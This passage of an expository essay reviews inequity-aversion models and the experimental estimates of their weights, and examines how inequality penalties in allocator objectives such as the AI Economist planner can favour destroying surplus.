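If beta is above 1, an agent that is ahead puts a negative weight, 1 − β, on its own payoff, so each unit it throws away raises its utility by β − 1. With a beta of 1.5, A is worth only 30 − 27 = 3 to the first person and B is worth 12, so they would throw away 18 units to reach equality. If both people had 12, the first would also refuse a free extra unit, because accepting it would give them a utility of 13 − 1.5 = 11.5, which is less than 12.

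The formula for how much the agent will give up to help the other does not apply here, because 1 − β is not positive. The agent would give up any amount of its own payoff to help the other, since the loss itself raises its utility until the gap closes.

Fehr and Schmidt excluded people with a beta of 1 or more as implausible, but a learning agent with a beta of 1.5 in its reward might avoid collecting anything until its neighbours have caught up. An agent that is behind and has an alpha below −1 would also rather have less, because the weight on its own payoff, 1 + α, is negative.

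### What the agent is able to do

With a beta of 1.5, the first person burns their surplus only if they cannot transfer it. If they can, they choose C, which is worth 20 − 1.5 = 18.5 to them, more than either alternative. With a beta of 0.8 they would also choose C, but they would keep A if transfers were impossible.

The poorer person's behaviour depends on the options even more. With any positive alpha, they prefer B to A, because destroying the first person's 18 removes the whole gap without reducing their own payoff. Once C is possible, a person with the same weights prefers this transfer to both A and B, unless their alpha is above 7. Above that level, the envy from C's remaining gap of 1 outweighs the 7 extra units they would receive.

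This makes it easy to misjudge an agent. A selfish or spiteful second person also picks C. If developers tested a learning agent only in environments where wealth can move from one agent to another, they could not tell these types apart, and the agent's behaviour might surprise them later if it could fine its neighbours but receive nothing from them. Money-burning experiments, in which people can pay to destroy others' earnings, are informative about alpha because the people who pay do not receive the money they destroy.

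### Whether alpha alone is fairness

People seem reluctant to call someone's dislike of having less than others "fairness" if that person doesn't also dislike having more. Shaw and Choshen-Hillel (2017), in *It's not fair*, tested this in four online studies with people in the United States. Participants read about an invented alien species, the Knobies, who claim that fairness is important to them. In the first study, some participants read that Knobies get very upset when they earn less than somebody else for the same work but not when they earn more. Others read the reverse. All participants then rated the statement "Knobies really care about fairness" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

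The second study described what the Knobies would sacrifice instead of how they felt. In one version, they would rather both people get nothing than take $2 while someone else gets $8, but they accept $2 when the other person gets $1. In the other version, these reactions are reversed, so they reject $2 when the other person gets $1 and accept it when the other person gets $8. The third and fourth studies repeated the two designs and added groups of participants who learned about only one of the reactions and were not told that the other was missing.

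| Study | Participants | What they read about | Fairness rating if Knobies mind only being behind | Fairness rating if Knobies mind only being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | Feelings | 3.48 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 101 | Sacrifices | 3.30 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 208 | Feelings | 3.27 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 203 | Sacrifices | 3.52 | 5.35 |

The difference is large and very stable, although the rating of 3.52 in the fourth study was only slightly below the midpoint. Participants in that study also rated whether Knobies have a sense of envy. Knobies who minded being behind but not being ahead were rated 4.96, compared with 2.06 for those who minded only being ahead.

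The difference in fairness ratings disappeared in the added groups, where the description did not mention which aversion the Knobies lacked. In the third study, both kinds of Knobies scored about 6.3. People who hear that somebody objects to getting less than others apparently assume that the same person would object to getting more. This may be why researchers could treat rejected ultimatum offers as a standard sign of fairness for so long without the term "fairness" sounding odd.

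The formula reveals a problem with the sacrifices in the second and fourth studies, though. Giving up $2 to cancel a lead of $1 is worthwhile only if beta is above 2, twice the limit in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Someone with a beta of 0.9 would eagerly share a lead if they could, but would still accept $2 for themselves and $1 for the other person if the alternative were nothing for either. So the Knobies whom participants judged not to care about fairness made the same choices as a normal inequity-averse person with an alpha above 1/3 would. The first and third studies are better evidence because they state outright what does and doesn't upset the aliens.

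Shaw and Choshen-Hillel don't think that lay intuitions settle how researchers should use the word, but they cite other evidence that the two aversions are separate. Children start to reject getting less than others at about age 3 or 4, but they don't reliably give up their own resources to avoid getting more until about 7 or 8. An audience makes adults more likely to turn down an advantage but doesn't affect whether they turn down a disadvantage. However, no known species is averse to getting more without also being averse to getting less, so disliking one's own disadvantage may be a step towards minding other people's.

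### Resentment as a way to enforce a norm

Defenders of alpha can reply that resentment at being behind is useful. John Rawls distinguished resentment of an injustice from envy of another's better position, and a person who gets less than others may feel either. In the ultimatum game, a responder with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0 can get a third of the stake from a selfish proposer who knows her weights, while without her resentment she would get almost nothing.

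But if she becomes the proposer, she offers as little as the other person will accept, because her alpha reflects only her dislike of getting less than others. The enforcers in the public good game needed a high beta too, since with a high alpha alone they would have been free riders themselves.

An experiment by Falk and colleagues shows how much of this enforcement comes from a dislike of gaps in earnings. Students in Zurich, in groups of three, each chose whether to cooperate or defect, where defecting paid the individual more and cooperating was better for the group. They could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In one condition, each unit of money spent took 2.5 units from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the other, it took 1 unit from anyone, so punishment could not change the gap between the punisher and the target, and inequity aversion predicts no punishment in this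 condition.

| | Punishment destroys more than it costs | Punishment destroys what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who punished | 68.5% (defectors) | 59.6% |
| Defectors who punished cooperators | 34% | almost none |
| Defectors who punished other defectors | 40.4% | almost none |

Most cooperators still punished when punishment could no longer narrow the gap, and they spent about 2.5 times as much on it. They did nearly the same harm to defectors in both conditions, as if they had a suitable punishment in mind and paid whatever it cost. Falk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was retaliation, the wish to harm someone who had acted unfairly. Alpha may still have contributed when punishment was cheap, but it can't explain why cooperators punished when doing so couldn't narrow the gap.

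The defectors did respond to the payoff gap, since only one of 46 punished anybody when punishing could not change it. A defector who punishes a cooperator is already ahead, so this isn't envy either. It looks like a negative beta, the desire for a bigger lead. Fehr and Schmidt had calculated that in a group of four, with a cost of 0.2 for each unit destroyed, a defector would need a beta below about −0.75 to punish a cooperator, and they considered such values implausible. Yet a third of the defectors in Zurich punished cooperators when it was cheap. The pattern was similar in a control treatment, where 102 other people responded to each other's actual choices instead of deciding in advance for every case.

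The reply is right that resentment can enforce a fair norm, but the resentment that did so in this experiment was mostly a reaction to what people had done. If a human alpha partly reflects such anger, as Fehr and Schmidt accept, a designer who copies that number into an agent's reward gives the agent the dislike of being behind without the reason for it. The agent would then have as much incentive to attack a neighbour who got lucky as one who cheated.

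## What experiments show about people's weights

Fehr and Schmidt chose their 1999 weights to fit a single game. Economists and psychologists have since estimated alpha and beta in dozens of experiments. Both weights are positive on average, as the 1999 model assumes, but they differ a lot between people and between tasks.

### The average estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi found 40 articles from 1999 to 2022 that fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to people's choices. About three-quarters of the experiments used students. Some articles report many estimates (one gives 21 values of alpha), so Nunnari and Pozzi computed a mean that gives more weight to precise estimates and allows for the similarity of estimates from the same experiment.

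| | Weighted mean | 95% interval | Unweighted median | Estimates at or below 0 | Average in the 1999 calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 | 0.12 | 57 of 145 | 0.85 |
| Beta | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 | 0.26 | 21 of 144 | 0.315 |

Someone with the two mean weights would keep everything in a dictator game and reject ultimatum game offers below about 24 per cent of the money. They would give up to about a third of a unit of their own payoff to reduce a richer person's by one unit, and up to about half a unit to increase a poorer person's by one unit.

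These figures come from a December 2022 manuscript. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), used 85 estimates and had means of 0.426 and 0.290, so more than tripling the data changed the means little.

The mean for alpha is less certain than its interval suggests. A simpler model that doesn't group the estimates by experiment puts it at 0.300. Imprecise estimates with a large negative alpha are also suspiciously rare, which could mean that some researchers got such results and didn't publish them. Correcting for this lowers the mean alpha to 0.34 and raises the mean beta to about 0.40, making beta the larger of the two, although their intervals overlap. Nunnari and Pozzi don't find the evidence of publication bias compelling, partly because a large negative alpha would be a strange preference for anyone to have.

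About 58 per cent of the variation in alpha is between experiments, and nearly all the rest is between estimates from the same experiment. Almost none of the variation between estimates is sampling error, so 0.467 is the centre of a wide spread that more data would not remove.

An average can also fail to describe any of the subjects. One of the estimates comes from an experiment by Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk, who sorted their subjects into three types. About 41 per cent had an alpha of −0.16, 47 per cent had −0.07 and 12 per cent had 0.44. Most of them therefore felt some goodwill towards richer people, and a small minority resented them strongly, but the average of −0.04 would suggest indifference.

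### Games and individual choices

The biggest known influence on the estimates is the kind of task. In some experiments, people play a game, such as the ultimatum game, in which their earnings depend on what others do. In other experiments, one person chooses between distributions and nobody can respond.

| | Games: mean | Games: median | Individual choices: mean | Individual choices: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
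| Alpha | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Beta | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The median alpha changes sign. If C is unavailable, the second person in the running example wants the other's surplus destroyed at an alpha of 0.30 but left alone at −0.07.

Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that alpha measured in games partly reflects a wish to repay unkind treatment, and that games encourage people to see each other as opponents. Beta may be higher in individual choices because the person choosing is solely responsible for the result.

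Part of the difference in alpha could come from the estimation method. Researchers often infer alpha from the lowest ultimatum offer that a person accepts. Someone who accepts every offer gets an alpha of 0, even if they would be glad to see the proposer do well. The method can't produce a negative alpha, so it raises the average for games.

### The same people in four games

If alpha and beta are stable traits, a person's weights in one game should predict what that person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this with 72 students at Royal Holloway in England. They dropped 11 whose answers were too inconsistent to give a single weight, leaving 61. Each student played four games in every role and learned the results only at the end.

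The weights were estimated from two of the games. Alpha came from an ultimatum game over £20, in which students said which offers they would accept. The median student had an alpha of 0.61, which corresponds to accepting £6 but rejecting £5.

For beta, students made 21 choices between two options. The first gave them £20 and the other person nothing, and the second gave both people the same amount, which rose from £0 to £20 across the choices. Someone indifferent between the first option and £x each has a beta of 1 − x/20. The median student was indifferent at about £9.50, which gives a beta of 0.525.

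The other two games were a two-player public good game, where each £1 in the pot paid each player £0.70, and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player saw whether the first had cooperated or defected before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. When the first player cooperates, the second player's utility is 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10β from defecting, so the model predicts that people return cooperation if their beta is above 0.3.

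The table compares the predictions with what people did, first for the whole group and then person by person. (The first row leaves out two students whose offers the model cannot explain.)

| Behaviour | Who should do it | Number who should | Number who did | Did it, among those who should | Did it, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | Beta above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
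| Pay nothing into the pot | Beta below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player | Alpha below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Return cooperation | Beta above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

In the first three rows, the group totals don't differ significantly from the predictions. But the people who offered half, free rode or cooperated first were largely not the people whose weights said they should. Somebody with an alpha below 0.52 was no more likely to cooperate first than anybody else. (The prediction in that row also assumes that players know how common the different betas are. In the first two rows, the model allows people on the other side of the threshold to behave the same way, depending on what they expect from others.)

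The last row shows the opposite pattern. The prediction for the group total is badly off, but a person's beta helps predict whether they return cooperation. Choosing an equal split and returning cooperation are similar decisions, since in both one person decides the other's payoff and nobody moves afterwards.

Twenty of the 61 students behaved consistently in a way the model doesn't capture. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles and paid at least half of their money into the pot, and eleven did none of these things. Blanco and colleagues suggest that such people follow or flout a norm of cooperating and expecting others to do the same. They conclude that the formula stands in for different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others.

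A person's weights measured in one setting may not apply in others. Fitting a single alpha and beta to the whole sample gave 0.91 and 0.38, very close to the 1999 averages, so a researcher who looked only at the pooled data would have thought the model worked well.

### How people feel and what they choose

In *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* (2015), Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter repeated the 1989 study behind the assumption that alpha is at least as large as beta. They also measured their participants' weights with the methods of Blanco and colleagues. The 717 participants were students in Nottingham, students in Izmir, Turkey, and American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk.

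Participants rated how satisfied they would be with different outcomes of a dispute, such as one over the proceeds of an invention. They also played the ultimatum and dictator games for real money.

| | Nottingham | Izmir | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minded being behind at least as much, by their ratings | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| Had an alpha below their beta, by their choices | 55% | 59% | 51% |
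| Median alpha | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Median beta | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Mean alpha | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Mean beta | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The ratings support the 1999 assumption and the choices contradict it. The mean alpha is above the mean beta in every pool, but only because some people reject everything short of an equal split and so get an alpha of 4.5. The median person has it the other way round. In Izmir the median corresponds to accepting 1 point out of 20. (Only 45 per cent of the Izmir students made choices consistent enough to use, so their figures deserve less trust.)

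People who said they minded inequality more were only slightly more likely to act on it. The correlation between ratings and choices was 0.13 for having less than the other person and 0.28 for having more. Beranek and colleagues consider three explanations: people may not take unpaid ratings seriously, they may find the realistic disputes easier to understand than the games, or the ratings and choices may measure different things. The last explanation is the most natural, since somebody can be unhappy about getting 5 out of 20 and still take the 5.

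Some evidence supports calling beta a guilt weight. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about guilt and shame had higher betas, but their alphas were no different.

### Binmore and Shaked's criticism

In *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Shaked (2005) attacked how Fehr and Schmidt chose their 1999 weights and the claims they later made for those weights. He emailed the pamphlet to more than 300 game theorists and later wrote an article with Ken Binmore.

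One complaint is that many sets of weights fit the ultimatum data, and Fehr and Schmidt gave no rule for choosing among them. For example, they chose a beta of 0.6 for proposers who offer half.

Shaked shows that this choice matters in the market game where five responders compete. The model predicts a very unequal result only if at least one responder has an alpha of 0 and the proposer has a beta below 5/6. Fehr and Schmidt's weights put everybody's beta below 5/6, which is why they estimated the chance of this result to be as high as 83 per cent. If the generous proposers had a beta of 0.84 instead, which fits the ultimatum offers equally well, the chance would fall to 0.6 × 0.83, or 50 per cent.

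He also points out that ultimatum data can't show which alphas go with which betas. Responders reveal their alpha and proposers their beta, but the data don't cover the same person in both roles. Fehr and Schmidt's explanation of punishment therefore depends on assuming that high alphas go with high betas.

Shaked also objects that Fehr and Schmidt's claims for their model grew stronger over time. In 1999 they called their test "rather crude", but in 2003 they wrote that the model made "quantitatively accurate predictions" for many games.

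In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) reply to Binmore and Shaked that they never claimed their weights were the only ones consistent with the ultimatum game. They wanted to check whether one set of weights had any chance of fitting several games, and they had called for further experiments. They don't mind if their critics call this "parameterization" rather than "calibration". They add that Binmore and Shaked now accept that their inequity-aversion model predicts the two market games as well as a model of pure selfishness does.

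Binmore and Shaked's alternative explanation is that people bring social norms into the laboratory and the framing of a game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt also argue that, without a theory of which norm a game triggers, this explanation could fit any result after the fact, whereas their own model makes predictions that can fail.

That last point is fair, and later experiments show its value, because researchers could measure the weights and find out which predictions fail. The result for competing proposers holds for any alphas and betas the model allows. The result for competing responders does depend on the weights, but it is less vulnerable than Shaked's example suggests. Only 7 of the 61 students in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues had a beta above 0.83. With that share and the 1999 alphas, the chance of an unequal result is about 74 per cent, not 50.

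The data support the explanation of punishment much less well. The correlation between alpha and beta was −0.03 among those 61 students, and Beranek and colleagues found −0.09 across their three pools. If we keep Fehr and Schmidt's weights but let alpha and beta be independent, only 4 per cent of people would be able to enforce cooperation alone, and 12 per cent could do it with a partner. The share of groups with enough enforcers then falls from 61 to 22 per cent.

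Students who demanded more as responders also offered more as proposers, with a correlation of 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt could cite this in their favour, because anyone who inferred beta from offers would find that it rises with alpha. Blanco and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that people who would reject a low offer expect others to reject it too, so they offer more to be safe.

### Motives that the formula leaves out

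The formula uses only the final payoffs. If people also care about how the payoffs came about, or about something other than the gaps between them, researchers' estimates of alpha and beta will reflect those concerns too.

Many of Charness and Rabin's subjects raised a richer person's payoff even at a cost to themselves. Blanco and colleagues cite Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel's 2004 experiments as evidence that some people value a richer person's gain, at least when nobody can respond to the choice. Someone who wants to raise the total payoff, or to help whoever has least, may therefore seem averse to inequality in one experiment and seem to enjoy it in another.

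The games probably measure reciprocity, the wish to return kind or unkind treatment, more than they measure a dislike of being ahead. In the experiment at Royal Holloway, people who returned cooperation also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and paid more into the pot (0.41). Beta, the weight a person puts on not being ahead, had almost no relation to either (0.13 each). So the generous offers and contributions seem to come more from reciprocity, and from expecting it from others, than from a dislike of being ahead.

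Reciprocity can't be the full explanation either. An alpha measured from rejected offers doesn't help to predict behaviour in the public good game or the first move of the prisoner's dilemma. It should if reciprocity explained everything, because expectations of reciprocity matter in both.

Some researchers add further terms to the formula. Ingela Alger and Boris van Leeuwen, whose experiment is among those Nunnari and Pozzi collected, allow for the possibility that people consider what they would earn if everybody acted as they do. Somebody may share for that reason without minding unequal payoffs at all.

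Merit is harder to add to the formula. It treats 30 units that somebody worked for the same as 30 units from a lottery, but people often don't. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2025, reports that luck affects people's views of fairness very differently across cultures, and that cognitive biases affect how people judge merit. People in one country might therefore approve of a gap that people in another object to, and some might object only because they have misjudged who earned what.

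Fehr and Charness conclude that mainly selfish people are a minority and that a considerable majority of the general population is either inequality averse or altruistic. In dictator games, people typically give away about 20 per cent of the money, and researchers have observed many behaviours of this kind with stakes as high as $10,000. There is good evidence that most people care about what others get, but much weaker evidence that a single pair of numbers can describe how they care about it.

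### Destroying money and withholding it

Most people who destroy money in these experiments do it by rejecting an ultimatum offer, giving up their own share. Their motive is hard to identify, because they may want to close the gap in payoffs, punish an insult or hurt the proposer. The dictator choices at Royal Holloway are easier to interpret, because the other person had not acted beforehand and could not respond.

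The last of the 21 choices was between £20 for the student alone and £20 for both people. The equal split cost the student nothing, yet 6 of the 61 students left the other person with nothing. That is a sign of spite towards somebody who is already behind, although with so few people some could have been careless. At the other extreme, 2 students preferred nothing for either person to £20 for themselves alone. They gave up £20 to remove a gap of £20, which requires a beta of at least 1.

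Seven students also said they would reject some ultimatum offers of more than half the money. Blanco and colleagues treat these answers as cheap talk, because almost nobody makes such offers and the students could expect their answers never to cost them any money.

Spite also appears in the larger samples. Nunnari and Pozzi found that 12 of 144 estimates of beta were negative by more than chance would explain. Each estimate describes a whole group or its average member, so a group with a positive beta can easily contain spiteful people. In their satisfaction ratings, between 24 and 35 per cent of the participants in each of the three pools preferred to be ahead. Far fewer people probably act on that preference, because ratings and choices are only loosely related. Still, Fehr and Schmidt exclude a type of person who does exist when they leave out negative betas.

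### Weights that people learn from others

People's weights can also change within a single session. In two online experiments, each with 200 Americans, participants first accepted or rejected, on their own behalf, ultimatum offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. As usual, they rejected many of the offers that left them behind and few of those that put them ahead.

Participants then made the same decisions on behalf of another person, the "teacher", and after each one they saw what the teacher would have preferred. One group had a teacher who rejected only offers that gave the teacher the smaller share. The other group's teacher rejected unequal offers regardless of who got more. Finally, participants decided for themselves again.

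Both groups rejected more low offers, but they differed in how they treated offers in their own favour. Compared with the first group, people whose teacher turned down such offers increased their rejections by 10 percentage points when offered 70 cents and by 15 points when offered 90. They also came to rate these offers about one point less fair on a seven-point scale.

In the second experiment, participants got no feedback on the most extreme offers. The group with the stricter teacher still increased its rejections of 90-cent offers by 12 points more than the other group. They had apparently worked out what the teacher cared about and applied it to a new case. A model in which learners estimate the teacher's alpha and beta also fitted participants' decisions better than one in which they learn a response to each offer separately.

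Participants gave their final answers right after the lesson, so the experiments don't show that the change lasts. Some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. But those who turned down 90 cents gave up real money, so they were at least willing to pay a little for their new standard.

### Copying people's weights into a system

Suppose an allocator adds up people's utilities, using weights from the literature. For two people with the same weights, distribution A is worth 42 − 18(α + β) and B is worth 24. The allocator therefore keeps A if α + β is less than 1. Otherwise, it destroys the first person's surplus if it has no way to transfer it.

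| Source of the weights | Alpha | Beta | Value of A | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 | 31.1 | A |
| All experiments | 0.47 | 0.33 | 27.6 | A |
| Games | 0.83 | 0.23 | 22.9 | B |

All three rows use weighted averages from Nunnari and Pozzi. A system built with the weights from ultimatum games would level down, but one built with the weights from individual choices would not. If the participants can't respond to each other, as when a platform sets their pay, individual choices are the closer match, because weights from games also reflect reactions to an opponent.

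The average beta also varies by region. It is about 0.48 in experiments in southern Europe and 0.28 in northern Europe and the United States, so a system that used the same weights in every country would misjudge many of its users.

Measuring each user separately avoids the problem of averages, but as Blanco and colleagues found, a user's answers about dividing money may not predict what the same user wants in a different kind of decision. It is safer to ask about decisions like the ones the system will make, and to check whether any plausible weights would change its choice. In the running example, C beats both A and B in every row of the table, so an allocator that can make the transfer doesn't need precise weights.

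A system that learns its users' weights may also influence them. If it shows people which divisions it chooses or other users prefer, it resembles the teacher in the online experiments, and the weights it measures later may partly be ones it passed on. Designers could check for this by measuring the weights of some people who haven't yet seen the system's choices.

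## Inequality penalties for an impartial allocator

An allocator that adds up people's utilities also counts any envy those utilities include. An allocator can instead consider only what each person gets, and rank distributions with a social welfare function that its designers chose. These functions differ in how much total benefit they give up for equality, and some favor destroying benefits just to reduce inequality.

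### Two tests

The transfer principle, or Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving a unit from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their order, never lowers the score. Monotonicity requires that one person's gain never lowers the score if nobody loses.

In the running example, monotonicity requires A and C to score at least as high as B, because nobody has less in A or C than in B. Neither test ranks A against C, so people who accept both can still disagree about whether closing the gap is worth a loss of 3.

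### The main formulas

| Rule | Formula | A (30, 12) | B (12, 12) | C (20, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + … + uₙ | 42 | 24 | 39 |
| Maximin | lowest uᵢ | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| Nash product | u₁ × … × uₙ | 360 | 144 | 380 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | explained below | 20.0 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | explained below | 17.1 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Rank-weighted sum | ¾ × lower + ¼ × higher | 16.5 | 12 | 19.25 |
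| Variance penalty | mean − 0.2 × variance | 4.8 | 12 | 19.45 |
| Gini penalty | mean × (1 − 3G) | 7.5 | 12 | 18.75 |

All of these rules satisfy the transfer principle, although the sum does so only because a transfer leaves it unchanged. The last two rules violate monotonicity at the weights in the table because they rank B above A.

Researchers have also used maximin in training language models on human feedback. Maximin ranks A and B equally because the first person's extra 18 units don't help the worst-off, so an allocator that used maximin alone would be indifferent between keeping and destroying those units. The usual fix is to compare the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are equally well off, which ranks A above B.

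The Nash product rewards proportional gains. Going from A to C multiplies the first person's payoff by 2/3 and the second person's by 19/12, so the product grows by a factor of about 1.06. The rule can't distinguish between allocations in which somebody has 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the others have.

The economist Anthony Atkinson's formula first transforms each person's outcome and then adds up the results:

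W = sum of uᵢ^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

When ε is 1, the logarithm of uᵢ replaces the fraction. The parameter ε sets the aversion to inequality. At 0 the formula is the plain sum, at 1 it ranks distributions exactly as the Nash product does, and as ε grows it approaches maximin. The raw scores are hard to read (at an ε of 2, A gets −0.117), so the table gives the amount that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. At an ε of 2, A is only as good as everyone having 17.1, although its mean is 21. C ranks above A once ε is above roughly 0.74.

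A rank-weighted sum, or generalised Gini function, sorts people from poorest to richest and multiplies each outcome by a weight that never rises with rank. Each weight belongs to a position in the ranking, so two people who swap places also swap weights.

### When a penalty prefers B to A

Atkinson's formula can never rank B above A. Each term depends on one person's outcome and rises with it, so A's first term is larger than B's and the second terms are equal. The same holds for any sum of strictly increasing functions. For the sum to satisfy the transfer principle, the functions must also be concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. A unit transferred from a richer person to a poorer one then adds more to the poorer person's term than it removes from the richer person's.

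The same rule can be written as an inequality penalty, so this safety doesn't come from leaving inequality out of the formula. Atkinson defined an inequality index as 1 minus the ratio of the equally good equal amount to the mean, so multiplying the mean by (1 − index) gives the equal amount back. At an ε of 1, A has a mean of 21, an index of about 0.096, and a score of 18.97. The penalty's weight still matters. If a designer multiplied the index by 5 before subtracting it from 1, A would score about 10.9, less than B's 12.

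The Gini penalty is the mean-minus penalty with the Gini coefficient times the mean as its measure of inequality. Its limit of 2 for two people comes from the weight that it gives the richest person. Sorting n people from poorest to richest turns mean × (1 − λG) into a rank-weighted sum in which the person in position k has a weight of

1/n − λ(2k − n − 1)/n²

The richest person is in position n and has a weight of (1/n) × (1 − λ(n − 1)/n). This weight is negative when λ is above n/(n − 1), which is 1.33 for four people and 1.01 for a hundred.

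For two people, a λ of 1 gives the weights of ¾ and ¼ in the table, and a λ of 2 gives 1 and 0, which is maximin.

With a variance penalty, an allocation's score is mean − w × variance. A has a mean of 21 and a variance of 81, because each person is 9 away from the mean. B has a mean of 12 and no variance. So the allocator prefers B when 21 − 81w is less than 12, which means w is above 1/9.

This form is worse than the Gini penalty, partly because its threshold changes with the units. Variance is in squared units, so the threshold drops to 1/900 if designers count in cents instead of dollars, and a weight that was harmless in dollars could make the system level down.

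The comparison with B also understates the problem. Suppose the second person has 12 and the first has 12 + g. The score is 12 + g/2 − w × g²/4, which rises until g reaches 1/w and then falls. At a weight of 1/10, the allocator prefers A to B, but it would prefer even more to cut the first person in A from 30 to 22. It would destroy part of the surplus in A at any weight above 1/18, and at any positive weight it would do the same whenever the gap exceeds 1/w.

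Using the standard deviation instead of the variance fixes the units, but one person's gain can still lower the score if the penalty's weight is above 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of people. This threshold is 1 for two people but only 0.1 for 101, so in a large group with one very rich person, even a modest penalty can favor destroying some of that person's wealth.

### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt to train an allocator on an objective of this kind is the simulated tax authority in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). In the simulation, 4 or 10 learning agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with its labour. Each run lasts ten tax years, and before each year a planner that observes incomes but not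 skills sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue is split equally among the agents.

The planner and the agents all learn by reinforcement learning. Training them together is difficult because every tax change alters which behaviour is rewarded, and agents that face high taxes before they have learned to earn may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and then taxes gradually, and made the early tax rates highly random so that the agents would learn to cope with many tax schedules.

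In one version, the planner maximised

(total coins) × (1 − G × n/(n − 1))

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned planner with a free market, a schedule adapted from US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates optimal tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. The planner beat Saez's formula by more than 12 per cent with four agents and by 8.6 per cent with ten. An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less production than in the free market.

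In the main four-agent economy, the planner also learned an unusual tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets on either side. The agent with the most building skill transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the comparison schedules. High earners learned to lower their taxes by concentrating their income in some years, but the planner still collected the most revenue.

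Saez's formula did worse partly because it assumes that people's decisions don't affect each other. In the simulation, a higher tax on the top builder reduced its purchases of wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents although they weren't in the taxed bracket. In a simpler economy of 100 agents who each made one decision and didn't trade, the planner and Saez's formula produced nearly the same taxes. That is good evidence that the learning method works, but in the first simulation the planner outperformed a formula that was used outside its assumptions.

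### The weight hidden in the equality index

The factor n/(n − 1) makes the equality index run from 0 to 1, because the Gini coefficient of n people can't go above (n − 1)/n. But it also means that multiplying the index by the total gives n times the Gini penalty's score with λ set to n/(n − 1), exactly the threshold at which the richest person's gains stop counting.

| | Total | Gini coefficient | Equality index | Total × index |
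|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 18/84 | 0.571 | 24 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| C | 39 | 1/78 | 0.974 | 38 |

A and B tie under "equality times productivity". With two agents, this objective equals twice the poorer agent's payoff. With four, an extra coin adds 2 to the objective if it goes to the poorest agent, 4/3 if it goes to the second poorest, 2/3 if it goes to the second richest, and nothing if it goes to the richest. The objective therefore places no value on the richest agent's own prosperity, although its name suggests a compromise between two goals.

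The objective gives no direct weight to coins the richest agent holds beyond the next richest agent's total. This did little harm in the simulation because the planner could only tax and redistribute, and those coins still affected the score through the taxes the agent paid and the materials it bought. An allocator with the same objective and the power to impose fines that nobody receives would get the same score whether or not it fined the richest agent down to the next richest agent's level.

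The objective also counts coins but not the labour that went into them. Zheng and colleagues trained other planners on an average of the agents' utilities, which subtracts labour. On that measure, the planner beat Saez's formula by more than 8 per cent with four agents and by 2 per cent with ten.

But this average is also flawed, because it can fall when one agent gets richer and nobody gets poorer. Each agent's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its income, so this weight shrinks as the agent gets richer. Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of income, labour is constant and the poorer of two people has an income of 12. The average is 2.75 if the richer person has an income of 30, but only 2.71 if they have 100.

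### Criticism and later versions

In MIT Technology Review (2020), the economist Doyne Farmer welcomed the first version's method but thought the tool wouldn't be useful for some time, because "the real world is way too complicated". David Parkes, one of the system's developers, agreed that the simulation needed many more agents. In the 2022 paper, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation isn't grounded in real-world data and that its policies aren't ready for use. They also say they can't explain the learned tax schedules intuitively, which would seriously handicap any government that had to defend one.

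*A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024) reused equality times productivity from the original system as one of the planner's possible objectives, in a world of six agents who could also vote on how to invest tax revenue. Dizaji calculated the agents' alphas and betas from the training data. There was some evidence that agents became more averse to being ahead when they learned to communicate under the most centralised government, but Dizaji calls the results tentative. The agents had not been given these weights to pursue, so the estimates may describe the resulting rewards more than what the agents were trying to achieve.

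*TaxAgent* (2025) replaces the learned planner with a large language model. In its simulated economy, the model's tax system produced the best social outcome of the four compared, which included Saez's. This doesn't resolve Farmer's objection, since the result also comes from a simulation.

### Sharing out power instead of money

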